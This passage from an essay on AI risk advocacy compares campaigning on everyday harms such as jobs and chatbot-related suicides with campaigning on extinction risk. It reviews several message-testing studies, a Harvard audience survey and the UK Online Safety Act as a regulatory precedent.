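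There is even less evidence about staff. An engineer who studies how to shut down rogue agents might otherwise have studied biased lending software or worked for a games company. People who work on existential risk would like to believe that their work takes nothing away from anyone else, and their critics have the opposite incentive, so both have reason to choose examples that suit them.

### Campaigning on everyday harms

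Some people who fear loss of control now recommend talking about it less. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by campaigners and policy specialists, argues that the public will demand AI regulation out of concern for jobs, children and relationships, and that the resulting rules can also reduce catastrophic risks. It argues that warnings about extinction fail to mobilize people because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These psychological findings come from research on other topics, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

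Google search data suggest that the risk of extinction has not taken much of the public's attention from AI's other harms. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on AI risk, but remained very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

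Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

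This method measures only how messages compare with each other. Someone who would write to her senator after reading any of the 18 messages still has to call some of them the least compelling, so the last-place ranking of warnings about extinction doesn't prove that they have no effect.

Extinction also came last in a British trial, but jobs did less well. Social Change Lab, an organization that studies protest movements, published the experiment in March 2026 as *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The 3,467 participants read about different harms, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The organization had sought funding to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use (Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message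 testing*), so it had no obvious reason to want a poor result for extinction.

Fear for jobs doesn't necessarily lead to action. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement about jobs made people more likely to want government intervention but no more likely to say they would sign a petition. Optimistic or balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about three points. Across all groups, almost 43% said they would sign, but only around 3% did. A possible reason comes from focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, where people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

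The essay compares a London march in February 2026, which drew around 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. The march was also only partly about extinction. PauseAI UK, which campaigns on extinction risk, organized it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and says the two groups were present in equal numbers.

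The essay also cites a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. This might suggest that people are tired of the warnings, but the apparent fall may come from comparing different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, report that concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls.

### An audience that came to hear about extinction

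Arguments about extinction can persuade people who choose to listen to them. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

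The average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The event had the most effect on newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

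The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who was one of the two researchers, even though the poll was anonymous. The study had no comparison group or later survey, so it can't show how long the change lasted. It also included no questions about deepfakes, jobs or other immediate harms, so it doesn't test the distraction hypothesis.

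The Harvard results are compatible with the message tests, because an hour of discussion can change the minds of curious people even if one sentence about extinction persuades hardly anyone to sign a petition. A campaigner with a small, interested audience could sensibly choose a different message from one who has ten seconds of a stranger's attention.

### Whether rules on everyday harms would help with loss of control

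Trippenbach and colleagues use chatbot-related suicides to illustrate how rules made in response to one danger might help address another. Public anger over the deaths could lead to laws that require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose liability, and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks.

The essay cites the Online Safety Act as a precedent. Campaigning after the death of Molly Russell, a British girl whom Instagram's algorithm had shown harmful material, contributed to a law that went far beyond her case. Ministers can add offences to it, and Ofcom, the regulator, can extend its codes without new legislation. This shows that a law prompted by one harm can grow to cover others. However, the extensions the essay describes, such as rules on chatbots and intimate deepfakes, concern what users see or what others do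 to them, and none requires developers to show that they can shut down an AI agent.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign might achieve only symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots, which could satisfy the public before regulators gain any new ability to deal with catastrophic risks. To avoid this, they say, campaigners would have to present each harm as a sign that AI needs broader regulation. Nobody has yet tested whether people who join a campaign about chatbots and children go on to support rules against loss of control.

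The plan looks weakest for jobs, although jobs did best in the American message test. The measures that Trippenbach and colleagues expect to carry over come from their example about suicides. A campaign about unemployment would more naturally lead to retraining, better benefits or a tax on automation, and a company could comply with all of these while training a model it couldn't control. Even a strict rule about products might not cover a model that a company never sells and uses only to write its own code. Campaigners on jobs would also have to ask for measures that reduce the risk of loss of control, such as outside inspection of the systems that AI companies use to automate their own research.
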